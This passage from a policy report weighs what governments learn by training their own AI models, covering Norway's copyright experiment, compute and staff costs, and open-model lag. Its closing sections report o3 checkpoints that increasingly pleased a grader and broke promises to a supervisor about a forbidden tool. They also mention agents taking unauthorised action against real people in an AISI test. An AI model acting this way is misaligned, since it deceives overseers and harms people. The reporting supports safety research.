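| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Newspapers and books first written in Norwegian | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
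| Fiction | −1.4% |

Training on fiction made the models' writing more varied but their grammar and punctuation worse. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate who can write a whole novel without a full stop.

Some of the 6.7% may come from training on more Norwegian text of any kind, which matters for the price of the copyrighted text. All four main models were trained on about 160 billion words, but the collection without copyrighted text had only 40 billion, so it was used four times. The full collection had 82 billion and was used twice. The National Library of Norway acknowledges a similar problem with the extra text, since the small fiction collection was used more than five times and the newspapers only about twice. The library describes an alternative, which is to remove one kind of text at a time from the full collection and train a new model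 from scratch on the rest. It estimates that comparing the two approaches would have taken about five times the computing.

This may also explain why the Swiss and Norwegian results differ so much. English text is plentiful enough that when a newspaper withdraws, many other sites carry the same facts, whereas Norwegian text is scarce and much of what the library holds in its archives was probably never on the open web. A government that legislates for a small language can't safely rely on results from English, so it has good reason to run its own experiment.

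### What the government did with the answer

In December 2025 the National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which collects payments for Norwegian rights-holders. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) cites Mímir as the two sides' basis for agreeing terms. The library pays 45 million kroner a year (between $4 million and $5 million), rising with inflation, for the right to train models on newspaper text and release them for others to use. Publishers can withdraw their work from future training, and nobody may use the text to make a model that delivers news. The first models came out on 10 August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, and the newspapers received their money in September.

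This study had the most direct effect of any discussed here. A ministry asked a question, a public institution trained models to answer it, and the same institution then negotiated a contract based on the answer. Testing a finished commercial model could not have answered the question, because Mistral, Google and OpenAI don't sell a second version trained without Norwegian newspapers.

But the answer applies poorly to what Norway went on to build. Mímir found that copyrighted text helped most clearly in models trained from scratch. In the pair that started from Mistral's model, it made very little difference, and the team hadn't tested whether that difference was more than chance. The library's new models also start from a company's model, as Nygård-Hansen (2026) points out in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's").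 So the government is paying for newspapers to train the kind of model that gained least from copyrighted text in its own experiment. It may still be right to pay, because newspapers might deserve compensation however little their text helps, but Mímir alone doesn't show that the money buys a better model.

In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and a writers' union complain that the 2027 budget has no money for the agreement they negotiated on books. They write that Mímir showed models improving with newspapers and books. That is true of the two together, but adding non-fiction to newspapers raised the gain only from 6.4% to 6.5%. On those figures, a government with money for only one would choose newspapers. There is no sign that the ministry reasoned this way, and the letter-writers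 could fairly reply that books teach long argument and literary style. The library's tests could hardly have detected that, since by its own account it had no proper way to judge creative writing.

### Who did the training?

Governments mostly left the training to others, or shared it. Seven of the ten people who wrote *Deep Ignorance* worked at AISI, but Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and pretraining, and Stella Biderman, also of EleutherAI, had the original idea. A cloud company donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. Stephen Casper at AISI led the comparison with other safeguards and the attempts to defeat them. AISI contributed testing skills it already had and gained a set of matched models that no company would have given it. Its staff also worked closely with the people who trained the models, and Collins and Evans would expect them to pick up some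 of the knowledge that way without doing the training themselves.

AISI seems to have been more involved in the protein study. Seven of the study's twelve authors work at AISI, including two of the four joint first authors. The models were much smaller, which probably made it easier for a testing body to take part in the training.

In Switzerland, researchers at the two federal institutes of technology did the work on the Alps supercomputer, and no ministry or regulator took part. Norway's National Library trained models with two universities, using a national computing service, the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and some of Google's chips. The library is a public body, but it doesn't regulate AI companies. The ministry that commissioned the work got its answer in six months without training a model.

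Commissioning an experiment is much easier than running one, but the people who commission it still have to understand the results. Someone in Oslo with a little experience of training models would have wanted to see one more pair before signing. Both would start from the library's chosen base model and get the same amount of further training on Norwegian text, one with the newspapers and one without.

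## What does training a model cost in money and people?

An official in Oslo who wanted that extra pair of models could have estimated the computing cost in a few minutes, since it depends mainly on how many parameters each model has and how many tokens it is trained on. Staff costs are harder to estimate, because governments have to compete for people with companies that pay more than any civil service.

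### From tokens to dollars

The rule of six operations per parameter per token follows from how training works. To predict a token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

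The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the British study of dangerous biology, had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. The Swiss could have used that computing to train about 275 of the smaller models instead. The formula slightly underestimates the total, partly because it ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

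Like the latest SEA-LION, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, 37 billion out of 671 billion. The formula for training compute uses the smaller number. Entering the total instead would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into money. They work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing and costs behind AI, and their equation is

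cost = operations ÷ (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The chips they consider have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which they assume is between 15% and 35% in pretraining. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With 25% utilisation and a price of $2, one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would need about 25,600 GPU-hours and cost $51,000. Across the full range of their assumptions, the cost runs from roughly $30,000 to $130,000. For comparison, Lu and colleagues mention a legal chatbot that New York City built for over $600,000 and then shut down because its advice was unreliable. At $51,000 each, that money would have trained about a dozen of these models.

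The Apertus team reported using six million GPU-hours for the final run, so we can estimate its cost without guessing utilisation. At $2 to $3 per hour, the run would cost $12 million to $18 million. Nobody in Switzerland paid this amount, because the state had already bought the Alps supercomputer, but other researchers couldn't use those hours.

A government without a supercomputer might pay more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under the company's multi-year contracts. A ministry that wants 4,096 chips for three months would be buying at short notice.

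### Checking a developer's figures

The same calculation can reveal mistakes in published figures. The table applies it to five training runs listed by Lu and colleagues. The last column shows how fast each chip must have run, as a share of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, if the reported hours are right.

| Training run | Operations | Reported GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Implied share of top speed |
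|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | 33% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $12 million | 29% |
| SEA-LION, adapting a 70-billion model | 8.4 × 10²² | 76,000 | $152,000 | 31% |
| SEA-LION, adapting a 9-billion model | 1.1 × 10²² | 1,350 | $2,700 | 225% |

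The last row must be wrong, because it implies that the chips ran at more than twice their top speed. Lu and colleagues also list eight chips for that run. If 1,350 hours was the elapsed time, the run took 10,800 GPU-hours and the chips averaged 28% of their top speed, which is believable. In that case, anyone who used the published figure to budget for a similar project would have asked for an eighth of the money they needed. An official could run the same check on a company's safety filing without having trained a model.

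The dollar figures for Olmo 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, often cited as evidence that training is cheap, are the GPU-hours priced at $2 each. The Olmo hours are what 1,024 chips would use in 56 days, the time Ai2 spent on pretraining and post-training together. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments, earlier models or the work of collecting text. That work can be slow because some text has to be created first. Singapore's team had to interview people because it found little online about farming in remote areas or the lives of migrant workers.

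Lu and colleagues warn that reported costs often cover only the final training run, but they still use DeepSeek's $5.6 million as their example of costs falling tenfold from earlier frontier projects. Training has become more efficient, but the computing cost of a final run is weak evidence for how much a government would save by waiting, because a project's other costs may not have fallen as fast.

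### Most of the money goes on experiments

Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. For a model like Apertus, that computing would cost between $14 million (1.2 × $12 million) and $72 million (4 × $18 million).

Company accounts suggest that the multiple can be higher. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went on final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. Two smaller Chinese companies spent less over a year but put a larger share into final runs: MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on them, and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training text and models that the companies never released. If a national programme spent in the same proportions, its total would be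 4 to 10 times the cost of its final run, or about $53 million to $188 million for a model like Apertus.

This second range is probably too high for a single national model. It covers all the research a company does in a year, including work that may never go into a product, and MiniMax's figures include a video generator that accounted for about 40% of its final-run spending. A latecomer should also need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for others, though Denain and Wu found only mixed evidence of this. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have had help that a regulator could hardly accept, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model, Claude.

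A government should copy as much as it can if it only wants a model, but not if it wants expertise, because most of the knowledge comes from experiments rather than from the final run that produces the model. For example, the Swiss team still doesn't know whether it set its large model's learning rate too low. Another full run with a higher rate would probably have answered the question, but it would have cost $12 million to $18 million. A low-cost programme may have saved money by leaving such questions unanswered.

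Mistakes cost less than one might expect. The average crash during the Swiss run wasted about 800 GPU-hours, worth roughly $2,000. Lu and colleagues write that even a brief hardware failure at this scale can waste a million dollars of computing. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 4,096 chips would have to stand idle for five days to lose that much, and the 16,000 chips that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model would have to stand idle for about 31 hours. A bad decision can cost far more than a crash. If the Swiss team had to redo its training on all 300 billion tokens it had processed using 8-bit numbers, the mistake wasted about 120,000 GPU-hours, worth $240,000 to $360,000, or about 2% of the cost of the final run.

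### What frontier companies spend

Companies don't publish what their newest models cost to train, so outsiders have to estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database at each date up to July 2026. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023.

These estimates include electricity and the chips' loss in value during the run, but they don't use rental prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study, priced training runs both ways and found that rental prices gave totals about twice as high on average. A fair comparison with the $12 million to $18 million for Apertus therefore requires roughly doubling the figures in Poleg's chart.

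The compute formula gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 16 times as many as Apertus used. If xAI's chips worked as efficiently as the Swiss ones, 10²⁶ operations would take about 95 million GPU-hours, which would cost $190 million to $290 million to rent.

A frontier run might cost $400 million by the cheaper method, or $800 million at rental prices. If the $800 million is between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on research computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total comes to between $3.5 billion and $8.3 billion. OpenAI was already spending $5 billion in 2024, and companies have expanded enormously since, so a state that tried to match them now would probably need more than this range.

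Frontier AI companies' spending on computing is rising quickly. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

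Much of the computing is used to answer customers' questions, so these sums aren't the price of a model. Customers also pay for this use, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter. A government that trained a frontier model for oversight would have all the costs of research without such income.

Buying the machines instead of renting them wouldn't help much. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. It also estimates that OpenAI's data centres already held the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Swiss team trained Apertus on 4,096 chips of similar power, less than 1/400 of that number.

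### Which people are scarce?

Staff used to account for a large part of the cost of a frontier model. Epoch AI found that staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of four well-known models, the newest being GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips and other hardware made up 47–67%, and energy only 2–6%. At those proportions, a national model with $14–72 million of computing would need another $6–69 million for staff. The range is wide because it combines uncertainty about the experiments with uncertainty about pay.

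According to Lu and colleagues, the scarcest people are those who have trained very large models before. They know how to keep thousands of chips busy, rewrite the low-level code that runs on each chip, and use systems such as Megatron, Nvidia's software for splitting a model across many machines. Designing a model also depends more on experience than on calculation, so a new team faces what Lu and colleagues call a "design tax" while it gains that experience. They warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years.

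A regulator could do without many of these skills, since it mostly needs people who understand data and testing. People who have trained small models usually know enough about both, and universities produce many more of them. A programme that tried to both build a national model and oversee AI would therefore spend much of its payroll on people whom the overseer needs less.

Lu and colleagues suggest setting a budget by looking at the stock-market value of companies that have built models of the desired quality. They admit that these valuations reflect much more than the model. A company's value depends on the profits investors expect, so it is a poor guide to what a team of public researchers would cost.

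### What companies pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. Some of the increase must come from hiring. According to a TechRadar article, the average cost is over $100,000 per employee per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That average covers the whole company, including sales and finance staff as well as researchers.

About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was in stock, which a government can't offer. The rest comes to about $430,000 a year per person, including any staff costs the company counts besides salary. The president of the United States earns $400,000, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000. So even to match only the non-stock portion, a government would have to pay an average AI employee more than twice what its senior civil servants receive.

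A government could afford to pay a small team this much. Ten people at Anthropic's average would cost $12 million a year, about as much as the final training run of Apertus at $2 per GPU-hour. Explaining to Parliament or Congress why ten officials earn three times as much as the US president would be much harder. Money would also become a serious obstacle if the government hired thousands of people, as a frontier company does. Anthropic has up to about 5,700 employees, if TechRadar's figure is right, and hiring as many at the same average would cost nearly $7 billion a year.

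### Lockwood's objection

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest hurdle for public AI and accuses its advocates of treating it as "just a matter of cutting a bigger check". Lockwood argues that governments will keep losing AI specialists to companies until they combine competitive pay with a clear, compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

The charge is slightly unfair to Sitaraman and Pascal, whose paper Lockwood was criticising. They expected "a more affordable mission-driven staff", meaning people who would accept less money to do public service. Lockwood replies that no such staff exist in AI, yet also claims to believe in the mission more than most people in big technology companies, and lists mission as one of the conditions for keeping staff. So they disagree about how large a pay cut people will take for the mission, and neither side gives figures.

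The evidence since then supports Lockwood on frontier models and the advocates on smaller ones. Public institutions have found people to train Apertus, SEA-LION and Norway's 17 experimental models, and AISI has found people to train protein models. But no government has assembled a team that could match OpenAI's. The objection is much weaker when a government wants only ten people to run experiments.

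The type of work also affects how attractive the mission is. Lockwood doubts that talented people would join "nebulous AI initiatives" that compete with faster private companies. Building a public chatbot that is always a little worse than the private ones might well feel like such an initiative. Checking whether a company's safety claims are true is a much clearer purpose, and a job at the company can't offer it in the same way. This gives a testing institute or a small research team a recruitment advantage over a national model programme.

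Pay and mission don't fix the problems of working in government, though. Lockwood says that government is slow because it works by consensus, and that poor performers can keep their salaries for life without doing anything important. Work can also stop altogether when Congress fails to pass a budget. When this happened during Lockwood's time at a national laboratory, the contractor that ran the lab kept paying its staff, but Lockwood points out that an idle data centre full of chips loses a great deal of money. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, leaving 4,096 chips idle for a week would waste $1.4 million to $2.1 million.

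### Borrowing people instead of hiring them

The contractor's role in that story suggests a partial answer. The companies and universities that run American national laboratories aren't bound by the ordinary federal pay scale, and can keep a team together through a political dispute. Other governments could give a research institute similar freedom, but this would put it at a distance from the regulator.

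Governments could also use university teams, as Switzerland and Norway did. Lu and colleagues think that strong research universities are essential for attracting and producing AI specialists. Doctoral students and postdocs already work for far less than companies pay, partly because they want to publish. But they expect to leave after a few years, so a university team suits an experiment better than a national model that needs constant maintenance. Commercial providers replace their models within months to about a year, and a government that wanted to keep its own model current would need to retain its team through repeated training runs.

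Governments can also take people on secondment. An engineer who wouldn't leave industry for good might spend a year in government, especially if the employer keeps the job open. But an engineer on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest when judging OpenAI's models, and might return with confidential information about its competitors. Secondments from universities and non-profits mostly avoid these problems. Sending officials to a team like Foreman's at Argonne costs even less, because the government pays only an ordinary salary and the person who gains the experience already works for the regulator.

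Special pay makes most sense for the few people who can't be borrowed, such as a chief scientist who decides which experiments to run and stays long enough to remember why earlier ones failed. Hiring one such person at Anthropic's average would cost $1.2 million a year, which is politically awkward but small compared with the computing bill for a national model.

### Three budgets

A research team of ten would cost about $3 million a year if salaries and overheads averaged $300,000 each. Forty training runs a year, each the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, would add about $2 million. The lowest estimate of the computing cost of a national model, $14 million, would therefore cover the team and its training runs for almost three years, and the $72 million estimate would cover them for fourteen.

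To test a claim about training data, the team would want more than one pair of models, such as three trained with the disputed text and three without it, each started from different random numbers. These six runs would cost about $300,000 at 6.9 billion parameters. Preparatory experiments would raise the total to between 1.2 and 4 times that amount, or $360,000 to $1.2 million. The same runs at the size of Apertus would cost $72 million to $108 million before any preparation.

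The staff numbers and times below are rough estimates based on the public projects and companies already described.

| | Research experiment | National model | Frontier attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.4–1.2 million | $14–72 million, or up to $190 million if spending follows the companies' pattern | At least $3.5–8 billion |
| Staff | 5–10, mostly researchers | 50–100, including specialists in large clusters | Well over 1,000 |
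| Time | 6–12 months | 2–3 years, then regular updates | 3 years or more, with costs rising throughout |
| What it would teach | What one change in training does to a model, with a comparison to prove it | How long runs fail, and how rules about data become working filters | How the most dangerous abilities emerge, and how the largest training runs work |
| What it would leave out | Abilities that appear only in larger models | Most of what makes frontier models dangerous, and any comparison at full size | The methods that other companies keep secret |

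## How far behind is a public model, and how much does that matter?

A national model that took two or three years to build would almost certainly be out of date on the day it came out. A regulator could still learn from it, but only as long as newer models worked the same way.

### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure the lag as the number of months between a model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4 months is the time since a closed model first reached 51, not an estimate of how long Z.ai will need to reach 60.

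A small difference in score can change a model's estimated lag by months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out in the same month and scores 149.9, which OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. The two Chinese models are less than two points apart, which is well within the uncertainty of either score. Their lags still differ by three months, because the best closed models hardly improved on the index between August and November 2025.

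Epoch AI smooths out such jumps by averaging. For every day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A government that sets its builders a target relative to the leading models, as South Korea has done, therefore needs to specify how it will measure the gap.

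Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure for the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can only measure the gap to the best released model.

### The models anyone can download

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, compared with an earlier figure of six to ten months from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Because both figures in the July post cover only hacking, the drop is not evidence that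 open-weight models are catching up in general.

The two ends of the new range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also built simulated networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, but they suggest that public models are further behind on longer tasks.

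CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were about four months behind. It found that the model lagged further in overall ability, where it was similar to a model from December 2025.

These tests came soon after a big jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved so much at hacking that AISI declined to predict whether open-weight developers would match them on the same schedule. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, and found it significantly below the latest closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months in October. Epoch AI uses different tests from AISI, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

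| Source and date | What was tested | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter count |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on long attacks |
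| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

### Where Apertus stands

The open-weight models in those comparisons come from companies, and public models are usually further behind. Apertus's lag is hard to measure exactly. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has not scored the original 70-billion-parameter version because it has no public API, which testers' software normally uses to reach a model. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025.

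Epoch AI's scores make that estimate believable. Swissinfo reports that Apertus performed well below open-weight models of similar size in the Apertus team's tests. One of those similarly sized models, Meta's Llama 3.3, scores 127.5 on Epoch AI's index, a level that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached by April 2024. If Apertus would have scored lower than Llama 3.3 on the index, it was at least 17 months behind when it launched.

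Version 1.5 is better, but the companies' models have improved too. In their October 2026 technical report, EPFL and its partners describe gains on nearly every test, and the smaller model follows instructions better than any model they compared it with. They also write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. In its reasoning mode, the larger model scores 37.3% on GPQA, a set of very hard four-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%.

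Other public models have been even further from the frontier. Falcon-40B, which the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, scores 103.5 points. GPT-4, released two months earlier, scores 126, a lead almost three times as large as today's average gap between open-weight and closed models. SEA-LION's builders, by contrast, start from a company's recent model, so they begin only as far behind as that model is. A government can have either a short lag or full knowledge of how its model was made, but no public programme has yet achieved both.

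A shortage of chips doesn't explain all of the Swiss lag. Kimi K2.5 has 148.2 points, although Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Apertus 1.0 needed. Some of the difference comes from text that the Swiss team chose not to use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a fully open developer has to do without some data and that performance suffers. But much of the difference probably comes from better methods, especially post-training. DeepSeek's V3 has 133.1 points. R1, which DeepSeek made by adding reinforcement learning to the same base model, has 139.9, although Epoch AI estimates that the amounts of computing used for the two differ by only about 6%. A government that trained a large base model and stopped there would miss the stage at which recent models have gained some of their most useful abilities, and perhaps some of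 their worst behavior.

### Lessons that survive a change of size

Knowledge about how to train models goes out of date most slowly. The rounding fault that spoiled one of Argonne's runs comes from the way computers store numbers, and would do the same damage in a model a hundred times larger. The check on the first error value in a training log works at any size, and most lessons about data also apply at any size. For example, a filter that finds email addresses but misses names has the same gap whether the text goes into a small model or a frontier one.

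The effects of data on a model are less certain. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made more difference to larger protein models than to smaller ones, so a regulator could rely more safely on the direction of such an effect than on its magnitude.

Long autonomous work is harder to study with an old model, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps in a row, as in The Last Ones, and has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each one. It finishes with probability *p*³²:

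| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are harder than others, but a slightly less reliable model may still almost never finish a long task, and then nobody can observe what it would do near the end. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus isn't yet at the level of other open-weight models as an agent. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A regulator could hardly have discovered this tendency in a model that gets stuck after a few steps. Officials also can't learn much about how teams of agents divide up a job, or cover for each other, if each agent usually fails at its share.

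A government can't learn the secret methods of a company such as Anthropic by training its own model, however good that model is. It can only learn what is possible, and therefore which questions to ask the company.

### Learning to please the grader

Very large-scale reinforcement learning may be the most important thing a public model lacks. During this stage, a program called a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer hopes the model learns to do what people want. It might instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly, and the developer could easily miss this because the two usually lead to the same answer.

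Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and gave each a different false belief. It did this by training the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards programmers who use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The team then asked both copies to write code and calculated

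grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when users like them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both preferences and negative for a model that serves its users.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The team also tried changing one belief at a time, which failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leaders must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. Setting two parties against each other prevents this inference.

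The team first checked the method on models trained to pursue known goals. It trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified one.

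The team then tested copies of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had saved these copies at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies tended to side more with the grader against users and leaders. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leaders, the copies' tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little.

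The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. An early copy of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

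The trend might instead have appeared simply because later copies understand better what a grader is, or absorb the documents more thoroughly. The small changes in the other pairings count against the second explanation, but hardly against the first. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and all of it comes from one training run, which was mostly on code. The results also do not describe the o3 that the public used, because that model had also had safety training. Even so, they are good evidence that something changed during the run that the finished model's test scores might not have shown.

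### Why the study needed OpenAI

An outside tester with access to the finished o3 could have measured how often it broke promises, but not whether reinforcement learning was responsible. Finding that out required earlier copies of the model, which OpenAI doesn't publish. The team also had to retrain each copy on the invented documents, which a company doesn't normally let outsiders do to a model at this stage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, argues that developers should look for this behaviour during training as well as after release.

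A government that had built Apertus would have had copies of the model from earlier in its training, but that model had not gone through anything like o3's reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, now matches o3's general ability, scoring slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. But the download includes only the finished parameters, not copies from earlier in training, so researchers can't use it to trace how a behavior developed.

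### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Defenders of small public models have a good reply, which is that nobody needs to train a large model if a series of small ones shows where the trend is going. Developers plan their own training runs this way. They often use an equation of the form

error = floor + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the amount of computing, the floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and *A* and *α* are numbers fitted to the small models. Suppose the floor is 1 bit per token, and models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations have errors of 3, 2.6 and 2.28 bits. Each tenfold increase in computing removes a fifth of the error above the floor, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations should have an error of about 1.82 bits. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error in a similar way, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

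Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To match that, a public research team would need roughly 20,000 times as many operations as each model in the British study of dangerous biology took, but only about 75 times as many as Apertus took.

But the average error is the easiest thing to forecast, and a regulator usually wants to know about a particular ability or habit. Those forecasts have failed in several ways:

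- **The small models show nothing.** This happened with viral mutations in the protein study.
- **The trend turns round.** On one reasoning test, OpenAI's models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.
- **The large model doesn't respond to training in the same way.** Apertus's two sizes reacted differently when the team lowered the learning rate.
- **Developers find better methods.** In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

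AISI was comparing successive companies' models over time, not a planned series of sizes. But a regulator faces the same problem, because the frontier model it wants to forecast will probably use methods that its own small models never had. A forecast is safest when the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones and the quantity being forecast changes smoothly. The recipe changes whenever a company changes its reinforcement learning graders or tasks, and promise-breaking may well not change smoothly.

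### Trying it on a public model

A public team could still test cheaply whether the o3 result appears elsewhere. EPFL and its partners have published copies of Apertus 1.5 from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy of their models on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. The same training on the larger Apertus model would take about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 20 million tokens = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, each copy would need less than 10 GPU-hours and cost under $20. Writing the documents and running the tests would cost more, but a regulator's own staff could do both.

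If the grader gap were larger after reinforcement learning, officials would have evidence that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, and a reason to ask every company for the same measurement. If the gap didn't change, they would learn less, because the Swiss team may not have done enough reinforcement learning for the problem to develop.

They could then train an open-weight base model for longer and save copies along the way. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ by about 2 × 10²³ operations, which would cost around $450,000 on the same assumptions. The actual cost might be several times higher, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. That is still far less than a national model would cost, and officials would learn more about this particular danger. But if the trend were still flat at the end,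 they couldn't tell whether it would stay flat at a frontier company's scale without testing copies from that company's own run.

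## Can testing companies' models replace building one?

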